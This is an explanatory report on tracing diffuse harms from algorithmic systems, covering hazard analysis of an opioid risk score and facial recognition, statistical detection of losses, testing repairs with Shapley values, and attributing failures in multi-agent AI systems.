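| What if the software provides no score? | Over-prescribing, if the score defaults to zero and the patient is susceptible to addiction |
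| What if it provides one? | Abandonment; most effective treatment not provided; patient gives up on the medical system |
| What if the score comes too early or too late? | Not applicable |
| What if it is too low? | Over-prescribing; inappropriate score; excessive false negatives |
| What if it is too high? | Under-prescribing; inappropriately high score; abandonment; most effective treatment not provided; patient gives up on the medical system; excessive false positives |

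The first answer already leads to a design change. A zero on the screen could mean that the patient has a clean record or that the software has no record, so the screen should show the prescriber which it is.

The second answer deserves the most attention because it doesn't involve a wrong score. For example, a patient has taken high doses of an opioid for years and also takes a sedative. The data and the model are correct, and her high score is accurate because she is at risk of an overdose. Her doctor reads the score correctly and could see her more often, change the combination or reduce the dose slowly. But investigators look at the average score of the doctor's patients, so the doctor ends her treatment, and she can't find anyone else to take her on.

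All three hazards in that row also appear in the row for scores that are too high. If the model were perfectly accurate, the "too low" and "too high" rows would be empty, but abandonment, worse treatment and patients who give up would remain. This is probably the most useful result in the table for a development team, because it identifies harm that greater accuracy will not remove.

The doctor's decision is arguably an error, and it is an unsafe control action that the analysis should list separately. But listing only that action leads to remedies aimed only at doctors and leaves the program that worries them unchanged. Whether it is unsafe to give true information to a frightened person depends on the context. If doing so always counted as a hazard, almost any true information would be "unsafe". The team's entry gives no context, only three hazard numbers.

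Leveson and Thomas require each entry to have five parts: the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action itself, the context and the resulting hazard. A complete entry might read: "The monitoring program provides a high score to a prescriber whose own record worsens with each high-scoring patient, and a patient who needs a controlled drug has nobody willing to provide it." The same score could be useful in a clinic where high-scoring patients don't worsen a prescriber's record. The complete entry also suggests a remedy that the hazard numbers alone do not, which is to stop judging prescribers by their patients' scores. The entry is still only a reasoned possibility, and the table doesn't show how often it happens.

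The team's "not applicable" for timing looks wrong. The CDC, the US public health agency, advises clinicians to check the PDMP when they start opioid treatment, at least every three months while it continues, and ideally before every opioid prescription, so a score that appears after the prescriber has signed is too late. A score can also appear too early, such as when a receptionist sees it before anyone has examined the patient. This example supports Leveson and Thomas's advice to review every cell marked "not applicable".

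In the 2022 version of the study, Jatho and colleagues add a check by asking the same questions with the direction of control reversed. The program constrains doctors, but doctors also influence the program's figures through their choice of patients. If doctors are treated as the controllers, refusing a high-scoring patient is an effective control action because it improves the doctor's average. Jatho and colleagues note that this reversal can reveal abandonment by doctors and refusals by pharmacists. An analyst who traced control only from the top down might treat both as random misconduct.

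### Eleven hazards and five kinds of loss

The team marked 35 of the 55 possible links (64%) between its 11 hazards and five categories of loss. Every hazard leads to at least two categories, and on average seven hazards lead to each category. This limits what a single repair can do. If the state made leaks impossible, it would remove a hazard that leads to all five categories, but an average of six hazards would still lead to each one. A plan that assumes each hazard needs one fix and each fix prevents one loss therefore misrepresents a system like this.

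The number of marks a hazard has is also a poor guide to how much it matters, because a mark shows that the hazard can cause a kind of loss, but not how severe the loss is or how many people suffer it. Over-prescribing can kill, but it has only two marks. The team's table for police facial recognition is even denser, with 129 of 189 possible links marked (68%). Four of its 21 hazards, including operator error and tampering with the database, can lead to all nine kinds of loss. Uneven performance between demographic groups can lead to only three, so a ranking by marks would put it near the bottom.

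Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the losses and prioritising the hazards that lead to the worst ones, but many hazards tie when most of them lead to most losses. Some of these links are artificial, because the PDMP list includes causes beside their own effects and the categories of loss are broad. Cleaning up the list should break some of the ties. For the rest, the team can compare each hazard's worst plausible outcome and the number of people exposed to it, then look for control actions that contribute to several hazards. For example, judging prescribers by their patients' scores can contribute to abandonment, worse treatment and patients giving up.

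### Developers as controllers

Choices made during development can contribute to further hazards. Jatho and colleagues modelled each phase of building the score as a controlled process, with the development team as its controller. They examined five control actions: defining the problem, defining the objective function (the quantity that training optimises), selecting datasets, selecting features and normalising the data.

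The four questions needed some adjustment. The team marked "not provided" as inapplicable in every row, presumably because a model can't exist without some objective and some data. It replaced the question about duration with one about quantity, such as whether there are too few or too many features. This part of the analysis produced nine unsafe control actions, bringing the total to 13 with the four for the score.

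The entries are very broad. Choosing the objective can lead to ten of the 11 hazards, all except a leaked score, and so can choosing the dataset. A developer learns little from the entry on choosing the objective, because it doesn't distinguish a harmful objective from a good one. Adding context makes it useful: "The development team chooses less drug diversion as the objective when the state's goal is fewer deaths." A reviewer can check that before anyone trains a model.

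The facial recognition analysis is more specific. The team divided the development side of its control structure into three phases: framing the problem and choosing data, designing the model, and monitoring it after release. It found 32 unsafe control actions. Several are hazardous whether the developers do too little or too much:

| Control action | Too little, or not at all | Too much, or at all |
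|---|---|---|
| Updating the photo database | Photos go out of date as people age, and new adults are missing | Each update can bring in mislabelled or tampered photos |
| Restricting which photos to collect | Unsuitable photos enter the database | The actual offender may be missing |
| Defending against attempts to fool the software | Suspects evade detection | More false matches and missed matches |
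| Alerting staff when performance passes a risk limit | Nobody takes corrective action | Staff tire of the alarms |

An analyst using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would look for a departure from the correct setting. In these cases, a competent developer could move the setting in either direction and still expose someone to a loss, so the team has to decide how much of each hazard to accept and record who bears it.

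The second study also corrected the first on timing. In the facial recognition case, it was useful to ask whether a control action came too early or too late, although the team had concluded in 2022 that this question was not useful for development. The delay itself is the hazard if developers define the problem after building the model, or become selective about photos only after training on ones they had no right to use.

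One entry shows why each setting needs its own row. It combines the match threshold with k, the number of candidates the software returns, and links low values of either to missed matches. This is right for k, because a short list of candidates misses people. It is right for the threshold only if the threshold is a maximum distance between faces. If the threshold is a minimum similarity, lowering it admits weaker matches and so produces more false ones. A developer who followed the entry without checking which kind of threshold the software uses could adjust it in the wrong direction.

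The operational side of the system can produce a wrongful arrest without any malfunction. Jatho and colleagues describe a warrant for someone who merely resembles a photograph, after a witness wrongly confirms the match. Suppose the offender is not in the database. The software returns the most similar face, as designed, and the witness correctly agrees that it looks like the offender's. A judge may then treat the software's match and the witness's agreement as two independent pieces of evidence, although the witness saw that face only because the software had picked it for its resemblance.

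The team reports that its analysis yields such scenarios "mechanically, without the need for unstructured reflection". That claim is too strong, because although the tables point to a false match and a wrongful warrant, somebody still has to notice that the two pieces of evidence depend on each other. The team also acknowledges that failures of this kind were already well known, so the case is weak evidence that STPA would have discovered them.

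### When advice becomes an order

A control diagram can become wrong without any change to the software. Rismani and colleagues observed this with the sepsis alert for preterm infants. The designers meant it to support doctors, who make the final decision. But if a hospital requires doctors to use the alert, the alert constrains what they do, so the analysts drew it as a controller. Under PHASE, analysts should therefore treat such roles as dependent on context.

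The PDMP score lies somewhere between these roles. According to Jatho and colleagues, most state programs require clinicians to consult it, and five of the top seven US pharmacy businesses require their pharmacists to use a scoring system. A duty to look at a number is not a duty to obey it, but the two can be close in practice. These hypothetical pharmacy rules all use the same software:

| Rule | Role of the score | Who can correct a wrong score |
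|---|---|---|
| Look at the score before filling a prescription | Advice | The pharmacist |
| Explain in writing why you filled a prescription for a patient who scores over 600 | Advice with pressure to follow it | A pharmacist with the time and confidence to object |
| Never fill a prescription for a patient who scores over 600 | Control | Somebody outside the pharmacy |

An analyst can tell these situations apart by asking what happens to a person who ignores the score. If filling the prescription takes ten extra minutes and leaves a note that an investigator might read, while refusing has no such drawbacks, the score partly controls the decision, however the manual describes it. The analyst should then repeat the four questions for each rule. Under the third rule, a score that is too high leads directly to a refusal because nobody in the pharmacy has the authority to prevent it.

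Rismani and colleagues found that the safeguards around an AI system can fall behind as it is retrained, updated and put to new uses. A system can also fail when its surroundings change but its software doesn't. At the VA, changes to the names and codes of medical orders have stopped some unchanged alert rules from working. Teams should repeat the analysis after a change to either the software or the rules for using it.

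### Errors to look for in the tables

Besides listing causes as hazards, analysts often describe an unsafe action by what the controller believes instead of the actual situation. For example, "The prescriber refuses an opioid when the prescriber wrongly thinks the patient is drug-seeking" includes one explanation for the refusal, so it leaves out a doctor who believes the patient but refuses for fear of losing their licence. Leveson and Thomas advise describing the true situation, such as a patient in severe pain whose overdose risk is low. The analyst can then include both mistaken beliefs and fear in the loss scenarios.

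Another error is to treat a person as a perfect safeguard. Someone might delete "score too high" from the table because a clinician makes the final decision. Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work in the worst case. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also treats human oversight as a controller and includes in its analysis how controllers could fail.

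Suppose a hospital appoints a pharmacist to review every refusal. The review may not happen when the pharmacist is on leave, or it may happen after withdrawal has begun. Even a timely review may achieve nothing, because the pharmacist sees the same score and has the same fear of investigators as the person who refused. Alerts at the VA have a similar weakness, because warnings about serious and trivial risks can look alike and a clinician may dismiss a serious one.

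Finally, a table can become too long to act on. One cell in the facial recognition analysis lists 15 hazards, and the 13 unsafe control actions for the PDMP score come from only two of its seven control loops. The VA team handled this better by putting the full list in an appendix, selecting 13 unsafe control actions for the main report, and looking for causes that several scenarios shared. It ended up with seven systemic factors and five recommendations. The first recommendation is to make somebody responsible for the alert rules after release. The recommendations follow sensibly from the scenarios, but the report does not test whether they reduce harm.

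### From an unsafe action to a test

To be useful, an entry in the table has to become a constraint that people can check. For example, one entry is "A prescriber stops a long-term opioid when the patient still needs treatment and no other clinician has agreed to provide it." Reversing it gives the constraint that the prescriber must not stop the drug until another clinician has agreed to take over.

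The constraint is clear but not yet testable, because two auditors could disagree about "long-term" and "agreed". It also has no exception for a patient whom the drug is about to harm. A more precise version might be:

1. If a prescriber ends opioid treatment that has lasted at least 90 days, and the patient still needs care, the record must name a clinician who has accepted the patient.
2. The first appointment must take place before the patient's supply runs out.
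3. If the drug is an immediate danger, the prescriber may stop it at once but must arrange for another clinician to see the patient the same day.

The numbers are illustrations, and clinicians and patients should set the real ones. A clinic may choose how to meet the requirement, for example through software, a coordinator or an agreement with a nearby hospital.

Before introducing the procedure, the clinic can have staff act out a case in which no one has agreed to take the patient, and see whether anybody notices. Afterwards, an auditor can use the PDMP to find patients whose long-term prescriptions stopped, draw 100 at random and check their records. If all 100 meet the requirement, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all such cases violate it. The auditor should also confirm that the appointments took place, because a record can name a clinician who never saw the patient.

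A clinic could pass this test by never accepting patients who already take opioids. A second requirement is therefore needed, derived from the unsafe action "a clinic refuses a new patient who needs continuing treatment when no other clinic will accept them". To test this second requirement, the auditor has to count people who never became patients and who may not appear in the clinic's medical records.

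## Detecting a diffuse loss and tracing it back

Most clinics wrongly refuse some patients, so an auditor who looks for such cases will usually find them. To learn whether a risk score adds to these mistakes, the auditor has to compare rates of wrongful refusal, which a single case doesn't show. Elizabeth Amirault's refusal in Fort Wayne, for example, would look the same whether hospitals wrongly refuse 1% of their patients or 1.5%.

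### How many people it takes

Suppose clinicians wrongly refuse 1% of the patients who need an opioid when they can't see a score, and 1.5% when they can. Among a million such patients, 5,000 more would go without treatment. A clinic with 200 of them would expect three wrongful refusals instead of two, and nobody there could distinguish that increase from chance.

Statisticians usually estimate how many people each group must contain with this formula:

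n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, known as its power. For rates of 1.5% and 1%, n is about 7,700 people per group. Groups of that size would contain about 116 and 77 wrongful refusals, respectively.

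Telling a rate of 1.25% from 1% takes about 28,000 people per group, and real studies often need more. Patients at one clinic share its doctors and rules, so 50 patients from one clinic provide less information than 50 from different clinics. With 50 patients per clinic, even a slight resemblance between them (an intraclass correlation of 0.02) nearly doubles the number needed. An analyst who compares 20 pairs of groups at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm even if no real differences exist, so it's best to choose the main comparison before looking at the data.

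Getting the records is harder than doing the arithmetic. A PDMP lists only the drugs that pharmacies dispensed, so the analyst has to get records of declined appointments from clinics and of unfilled prescriptions from pharmacies. Reviewers must then judge which refusals were wrongful, preferably without seeing the score. Complaints are a poor substitute because, as with Avola, nobody may be adding them up.

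Even a clear difference wouldn't show that the score caused it. Clinics that use scores may treat sicker patients or work under stricter licensing boards. If the state introduces scores at clinics in a random order, the analyst can rule out most such explanations.

### Comparing people with the same score

Analysts can also look for a loss by checking whether the same score means the same thing for different people. In a well-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that a US hospital used to choose patients for a program of extra care. The hospital's records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically.

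The researchers grouped patients by score and counted their chronic illnesses. At the cutoff for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. If the hospital had given equally sick patients equal priority, the share of qualifying patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost rather than how ill the patient was. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per person each year than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. An audit comparing predicted and actual costs would have found little wrong, because the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the predictions with how ill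 patients were, which the software wasn't trained to predict.

They then worked with the vendor to change the training target. In the vendor's national data on 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A new model that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence that most of the bias came from one component, the training target. However, the figure measures who would qualify for help, not whether anyone's health improved.

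An analyst could do something similar with a PDMP score by comparing overdose rates between patients with and without cancer who all score 600. If those with cancer overdose less often, the score overstates their risk. The comparison works best where clinicians can't see the score, since otherwise they may refuse prescriptions to one group more often and change its overdose rate. It also needs many overdoses. The 13 deaths behind Bamboo Health's newer figures would be far too few to divide between groups.

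### What existing measures cover

Researchers have published hundreds of ways to measure whether a system is fair, private or transparent, and an analyst might hope to choose one of those. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 such measures from 257 computing papers and recorded which component each one assesses. Some measures assess more than one:

| Component | Share of measures | What it would cover for a PDMP score |
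|---|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% | Error rates on test data |
| Output | 42.6% | How high scores are distributed between groups |
| Interaction between user and output | 25.4% | Whether a clinician follows the score |
| Data | 16.2% | Whether the records represent all kinds of patient |

Few measures cover a whole system, and most of those are about energy use or other aspects of sustainability. Lost opportunities or resources, such as a loan or medical treatment, are among the losses that matter most in the PDMP case. Of the 198 measures related to them, 83.8% assess the model and only 7.1% assess the interaction between the user and the output.

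Coverage of harms is also uneven. Measures of interpersonal harm, such as lost privacy or control, make up 29.2% of the total. Measures of harm to society make up 25.9%, but they all concern poor understanding of the system or damage to the environment, and none covers cultural, economic or political harm. An analyst would need other measures to find out whether patients have stopped trusting doctors. Measures of unequal quality of service make up only 6.7%.

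*Measuring What Matters* found that none of the papers it reviewed traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced. Obermeyer and colleagues came closer than most by measuring illness, but they too traced the effect only as far as who qualified for care. The review covers computing papers collected up to February 2024, so it may have missed work in medicine or public health, where researchers more often follow patients.

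Only 26.9% of the measures came with a criterion for interpreting the result, and a criterion borrowed from elsewhere can hide a loss. One rule of thumb for fairness requires the disadvantaged group's success rate to be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. If clinics wrongly refuse 1.5% of one group and 1% of another, the acceptance rates are 98.5% and 99%. The ratio of these rates is 99.5%, which passes the test, even though people in the disadvantaged group are 50% more likely to be wrongly refused. When losses are rare, the analyst should compare the groups' loss rates.

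Only a few of the papers, all on energy and emissions, discussed using their measures for long-term monitoring. Scores from prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs) need such monitoring because their meaning changed after illicit fentanyl spread. Repeating the same comparison every year would show whether a loss is growing and roughly when it began.

### Tracing one misdiagnosis

Once an analyst knows that a loss exists, the control diagram helps to narrow down where it came from. In PHASE, Rismani and colleagues use the sepsis alert for preterm infants as an example. A doctor misdiagnoses an infant after using the alert, and the analyst works back through the diagram to find where control was inadequate. The case is hypothetical. They identify three possible sources, and the last column adds a check that could help to tell them apart:

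| Source | What the diagram reveals | A check |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in the data | The people who built the model have no feedback link with the people who collected the data | Does the model fail mainly on infants with a condition that the training data lack? |
| A flaw in the model | The rule that turns readings into an alert is inadequate | Does the model fail even on conditions that the data cover well? |
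| A misunderstanding in use | The doctor has a mistaken belief about what the alert means | Was the alert correct, and did the doctor still order the wrong test? |

An audit of the model alone could miss the third source, because the alert might pass every test of accuracy and fairness while doctors trust it too much or misread it.

Rismani and colleagues point out that one harm can also come from a combination of causes, such as a gap in the data and a user's misunderstanding. Suppose the training data contain no infants on a certain type of ventilator, so the software gives no alert for one who has sepsis. The doctor believes that no alert means no infection and delays the blood test. Either of two changes could have saved this infant, because complete data might have produced an alert, and a doctor who knew the software's limits might have ordered the test anyway.

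Another hospital has the same gap in its data, but its doctors have learned to ignore alerts. This hospital needs both repairs, because completing the data would produce an alert that nobody acts on, and persuading doctors to respond to alerts would not help an infant who never triggers one. The diagram would show the same two weak points in each hospital, so an analyst has to test the repairs to find out which situation applies.

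### Testing repairs together

When two parts are suspect, repairing one and counting the losses again isn't enough. The analyst should test four versions of the system: unrepaired, with each repair alone, and with both. These invented examples show why, with losses counted per 10,000 patients:

| Version | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40 | 40 |
| One part repaired | 15 | 40 |
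| The other part repaired | 15 | 40 |
| Both repaired | 10 | 10 |

In Example A, the score counts three surgeons at one hospital as three prescribers, and the clinic turns away high-scoring patients without examining them. If the vendor corrects the count, the clinic has less reason to refuse these patients. If the clinic examines everyone, it learns about the operations despite the high score. Either repair alone prevents 25 of the 40 losses, and both together prevent 30. An analyst who tested the repairs separately and added the results might credit them with preventing 50 losses, more than actually occur.

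In Example B, patients have neither a doctor who will prescribe nor a pharmacy that will fill the prescription. Finding them only a willing doctor or only a willing pharmacy would not get them the medication. A state that tried each remedy in a separate pilot would see no improvement in either and might drop both, although together they would prevent 30 losses.

Some analysts divide the credit with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. To calculate a part's Shapley value, an analyst imagines making the repairs one after another, notes how many losses this part's repair prevents when its turn comes, and averages that number over every possible order. For two parts there are two orders:

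- **Example A.** A part's repair prevents 40 − 15 = 25 losses if it comes first and 15 − 10 = 5 if it comes second. The average is (25 + 5) / 2 = 15.
- **Example B.** A part's repair prevents 40 − 40 = 0 losses if it comes first and 40 − 10 = 30 if it comes second. The average is (0 + 30) / 2 = 15.

In both examples, the two shares add up to the 30 avoidable losses, so no loss is counted twice. But each part's share is 15 in both examples, even though they call for opposite decisions. In Example A, a manager with a limited budget should make the cheaper repair and may reasonably stop there, since the other would prevent only 5 more losses. In Example B, the manager should pay for both repairs or neither.

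The analyst can keep this information by also reporting the interaction, which is the effect of both repairs together minus the sum of their separate effects. It is 30 − 50 = −20 in Example A and 30 − 0 = 30 in Example B. A negative number means the repairs partly replace each other, and a positive one means they depend on each other. The interaction would be zero if each repair prevented 15 losses whether or not anyone made the other. With only two parts, publishing all four counts is simpler.

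Such tests can require many patients when losses are rare. By the formula above, distinguishing 40 losses per 10,000 from 15 takes about 7,000 patients per group. Distinguishing 15 from 10, to find out whether the second repair in Example A is worth making, takes about 78,000. The number of versions to test also doubles with each added part, from eight for three parts to 1,024 for ten.

### Repair tests on software agents

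Software agents are easier to study than patients because a researcher can change one step and run the whole task again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, did this with a simulated task that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, so correcting either one would prevent the failure, as in Example A. Testing one step at a time gave the steps more total credit than there was to share. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and almost nothing for an irrelevant third. Together they came to 0.909, very close to the true total of 0.91.

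A list of sufficient repairs is more useful than shares of credit to an engineer who wants to know what to repair. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, wrote a program that produces such a list. It replaces a suspect message between agents with a correct copy and reruns the task, then tries pairs of messages where no single replacement was enough. It returns every smallest set of replacements that works. It would return two sets of one replacement each for Example A, if success meant getting down to 15 losses, and one set of two replacements for Example B.

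The researchers tested the program on 90 simulated workflows. In a third of them one message was at fault, in a third either of two repairs was enough, and in a third both repairs were necessary. Testing messages one at a time missed every case that needed both repairs. Choosing the two messages with the highest Shapley values succeeded only in those cases, because it always recommended two repairs. The program found the right answer in all 90 workflows and needed 25 reruns on average, compared with 56 for an exhaustive search. In a smaller test with real language models, it was right in all 24 cases.

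These results depend on information that an investigator rarely has. Li and colleagues supplied the correct copy of each message, and their program had a record of which messages affected which. When they hid a random 10% of those connections, the program found the complete answer in only 55% of cases. A record of who influenced whom in a hospital would probably be missing more than 10% of the connections.

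Chance can also make a useless repair look successful. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a method called DoVer accepts a repair if the task succeeds in at least two of three reruns. If unrepaired reruns succeed 46% of the time, as in Paliskara and colleagues' group orders, a repair that does nothing passes this test 44% of the time. *Repairs for Whom?* instead scores a repair by how much it improves on rerunning the task unchanged.

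### Three parts of a captioning system

An older experiment tested repairs on a system that people were already using. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied software that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists the objects and activities in the picture, a language model turns the words into 500 possible captions, and a ranker picks the best. Building a better version of each part would have taken months, so the researchers paid online workers to correct its output by hand. They fed the corrections back into the system and asked other workers to judge the captions for 1,000 images:

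| Part corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the ranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. The separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points and the joint gain is 29.1, so on average the repairs overlapped little and didn't depend heavily on each other. Particular parts could still interact strongly. The table covers five of the eight possible versions, which isn't enough to calculate Shapley values.

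Some corrections made the captions worse. In one picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model gave a bear in glasses such a low probability that it wrote about a person instead. Correcting only the activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions slightly, from 57.8% to 57.1%, although a developer who measured only the detector's accuracy would have recorded an improvement.

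The whole set of corrections cost $1,850, a small price for learning where to spend months of work. But the workers' corrections were probably better than any software the designers could have built at the time, so the gains are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The method also requires people to understand what passes between the parts. Workers can correct a list of objects, but not the long strings of numbers passed between the layers of a neural network.

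### Which agent made the mistake?

When developers can't practically test every repair, they may ask a language model to read the record of a failed task and identify what caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called Who&When to test how well this works. The benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 teams of AI agents that tried to answer questions using tools such as web browsers. For each failure, three experts labelled the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error, which took them 84 hours in total.

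The study defined a decisive error as one whose correction, with later steps adjusted to fit, would turn the failure into a success. If there were several, it used the earliest. In 2025, the best result for identifying the right agent was 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the exact step was 14.2%. Giving the model the whole record at once worked best for finding the agent, while showing it one step at a time was usually better for finding the step.

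Results improved considerably in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) first has a language model map which steps used information from which earlier steps. The model then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects through the map, and chooses the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. In one case, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved both lists correctly, but a second overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing them, so the final answer was five instead of six. The method correctly identified the comparison as the source of the error, rather than the retrieval or the final answer.

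On Who&When, DeFA named the right agent in up to 72.3% of cases and the exact step in up to 52.7%. The best of seven other methods reached 64.1% and 43.5%. Better language models explain part of the progress since 2025. The original study's method of repeatedly halving the record found the step in at most 24% of cases in 2025, and in 31.5% to 37.5% with the models that Deng and colleagues used. DeFA may not have the highest step accuracy, because *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports the best result on both parts of the benchmark.

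Some evidence suggests that the diagnoses are useful. When Deng and colleagues fed them into a program that writes reusable instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's usual procedure. Still, even at DeFA's best accuracy, about 277 of every 1,000 diagnoses would lead a developer to work on the wrong agent.

### High scores for the wrong reason

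DeFA did even better on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where it identified the responsible agent in up to 85.4% of a selection of 300 text records and the step in up to 80.3%. *ReCast* (2026) reports that this benchmark was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the 12,326 runs that then failed. The error that caused each failure is therefore known without relying on experts' opinions. But an inserted error can leave traces that a natural one wouldn't.

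Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such traces in two of the benchmark's agent systems. A simple program that read each step's reasoning in isolation picked out the faulty step in 95% to 100% of cases. In one system, which plays a text game about household tasks, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. A program could therefore find the error almost every time by choosing the last step with any reasoning, without interpreting the text.

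The researchers trained language models on this system's labels, and these models scored almost 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Every answer that became wrong named a step after the error, so a developer who relied on these models would blame an agent that had only inherited the mistake. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. DeFA uses general-purpose models, so it is probably less vulnerable, though Xu and Gao didn't test it.

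The mixture of failures in a benchmark can also determine which method looks best. On AFTraj, which combines inserted and natural failures, GPT-4.1 and a program that used only the words in each step were both right 50.3% of the time. The program did better on inserted failures (65.7% against 48.1%) but much worse on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). The results on natural failures matter more for investigating real incidents.

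In a third benchmark, Aegis, the task is to name all the agents at fault. On a common measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When Xu and Gao counted only exactly correct answers, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. Similarly, an investigator who concludes that everyone contributed to a diffuse loss will always be partly right, but will give nobody a reason to change anything in particular.

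### When there is no single right answer

All these scores assume that the labels are correct, but experts often disagree about them. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced engineers to examine 289 failed runs independently and mark every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have worked. For example, one engineer might expect the agents to search the web first, while another thinks that starting with code is reasonable.

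The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse than they are by marking defensible answers as wrong. That probably explains part of the models' low scores. When the researchers asked models for several diagnoses and ranked the steps by how often each came up, the rankings matched the engineers' far better than chance. But this scoring gives credit for partial agreement, so we can't tell how many of the errors on Who&When were defensible.

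Even experts who agree on the facts can blame different steps for a failure because they follow different rules. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error, while Shah chooses the latest step at which deciding again would still make a difference. If a task fails only when two successive errors both occur, correcting either would save it, so experts using different rules can blame different agents for the same run.

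The earliest-error rule has the same weakness as the Shapley value. Suppose the two faulty parts in Example A are agents that act one after the other. Correcting either one prevents most failures, and the rule attributes the failure to the one that acted first. In Example B, correcting the first agent achieves nothing unless the second also changes. But the definition allows later steps to be adjusted after a correction, so the second repair can count as one of those adjustments, and the rule can again identify only the first agent. A developer who received these labels would repair only the first agent in both cases, which would work only in Example A.

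A label is therefore a suggestion about what to test. Before changing an agent, a developer should rerun the failed task several times with the proposed repair and several times without it. If the repair doesn't help, the developer should try it together with repairs to other steps that experts or models have marked. The failure report should list every repair that worked, including any that worked only in combination.

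Labels are more reliable in aggregate. In the one hand-built team on Who&When, all three of the 2025 methods identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure, as the experts did, although the methods were often wrong about individual failures. The aggregate result is enough to decide which agent to improve first, but not to blame a particular supplier for a particular patient's loss, even leaving aside what a court would accept as proof of causation.

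## Deciding who must act when several parties contributed

When people ask who was responsible for a loss, they may mean who caused it, who can prevent the next one or who should pay for it. These can be different parties. An organisation that asks only who caused the loss may find that several parties did, blame none of them and change nothing.

Consider a hypothetical patient who has had three operations at one hospital. The formula used by the vendor of the prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) counts her three surgeons as three prescribers, so her score is high. Her doctor, whom the state judges partly by patients' scores, stops her opioid without arranging for anyone to take over. Another doctor writes her a prescription, but she takes it to a pharmacy chain that makes its pharmacists justify filling one for a high-scoring patient, and the pharmacist refuses. She goes into withdrawal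 and spends three nights in hospital.

| Party | What it contributed | What it could change | A reason to make it pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Counted one hospital's surgeons separately | The formula, wherever clinicians use it | It earns money from the score |
| State | Judged the doctor by her patients' scores | That practice, for all its prescribers | It chose the policy |
| Pharmacy chain | Made refusing easier than filling | The rule, in all its shops | It can insure itself |
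| Prescriber | Stopped the drug without a handover | Her own practice | She neglected her patient |

The prescriber is the easiest to fault, but retraining her protects only her own patients. The state could remove a reason for refusals statewide. A correction by the vendor would reach further. In an informal search, Jatho and colleagues found that 27 of 51 US jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) used a machine learning score in their monitoring programs, and many shared one vendor. A patient who wants compensation might do best to sue the pharmacy chain, which has money and insurance. Shapley shares would at most help establish cause, since they don't measure fault or the ability to pay.

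### The problem of many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the "problem of many hands" to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a harm, the person who acted last may not be the one who made the important decision. She found this problem at four levels. Several people in a company share the decisions about a product. Separate teams write parts of it, often with code from elsewhere. The finished program may depend on other programs, and the hardware can also be at fault. Someone investigating why an automated insulin pump gave a wrong dose might have to examine all four levels.

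*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) explains that machine learning involves still more people. Some define the problem and choose the data, while others train the model, select a version or monitor it in use. The model may build on one that another company trained for general purposes. If that company never said what its model was suitable for, and a customer used it for something unsuitable, each can plausibly blame the other.

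Developers can also use statistical error as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues describe a tumour detector that is right 94% of the time. When it misses a tumour, its engineers can answer that they expected some errors. A PDMP vendor could similarly describe every wrong flag as within its published error rate. But people decided that this rate was good enough for this use, and a hospital can ask them to defend that decision.

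Cooper and colleagues nevertheless describe tracing such harms as "an addressable technical challenge". The repair tests on software agents support this view, but an investigator can rarely rerun a task whose parts belong to different companies.

### What each company can see

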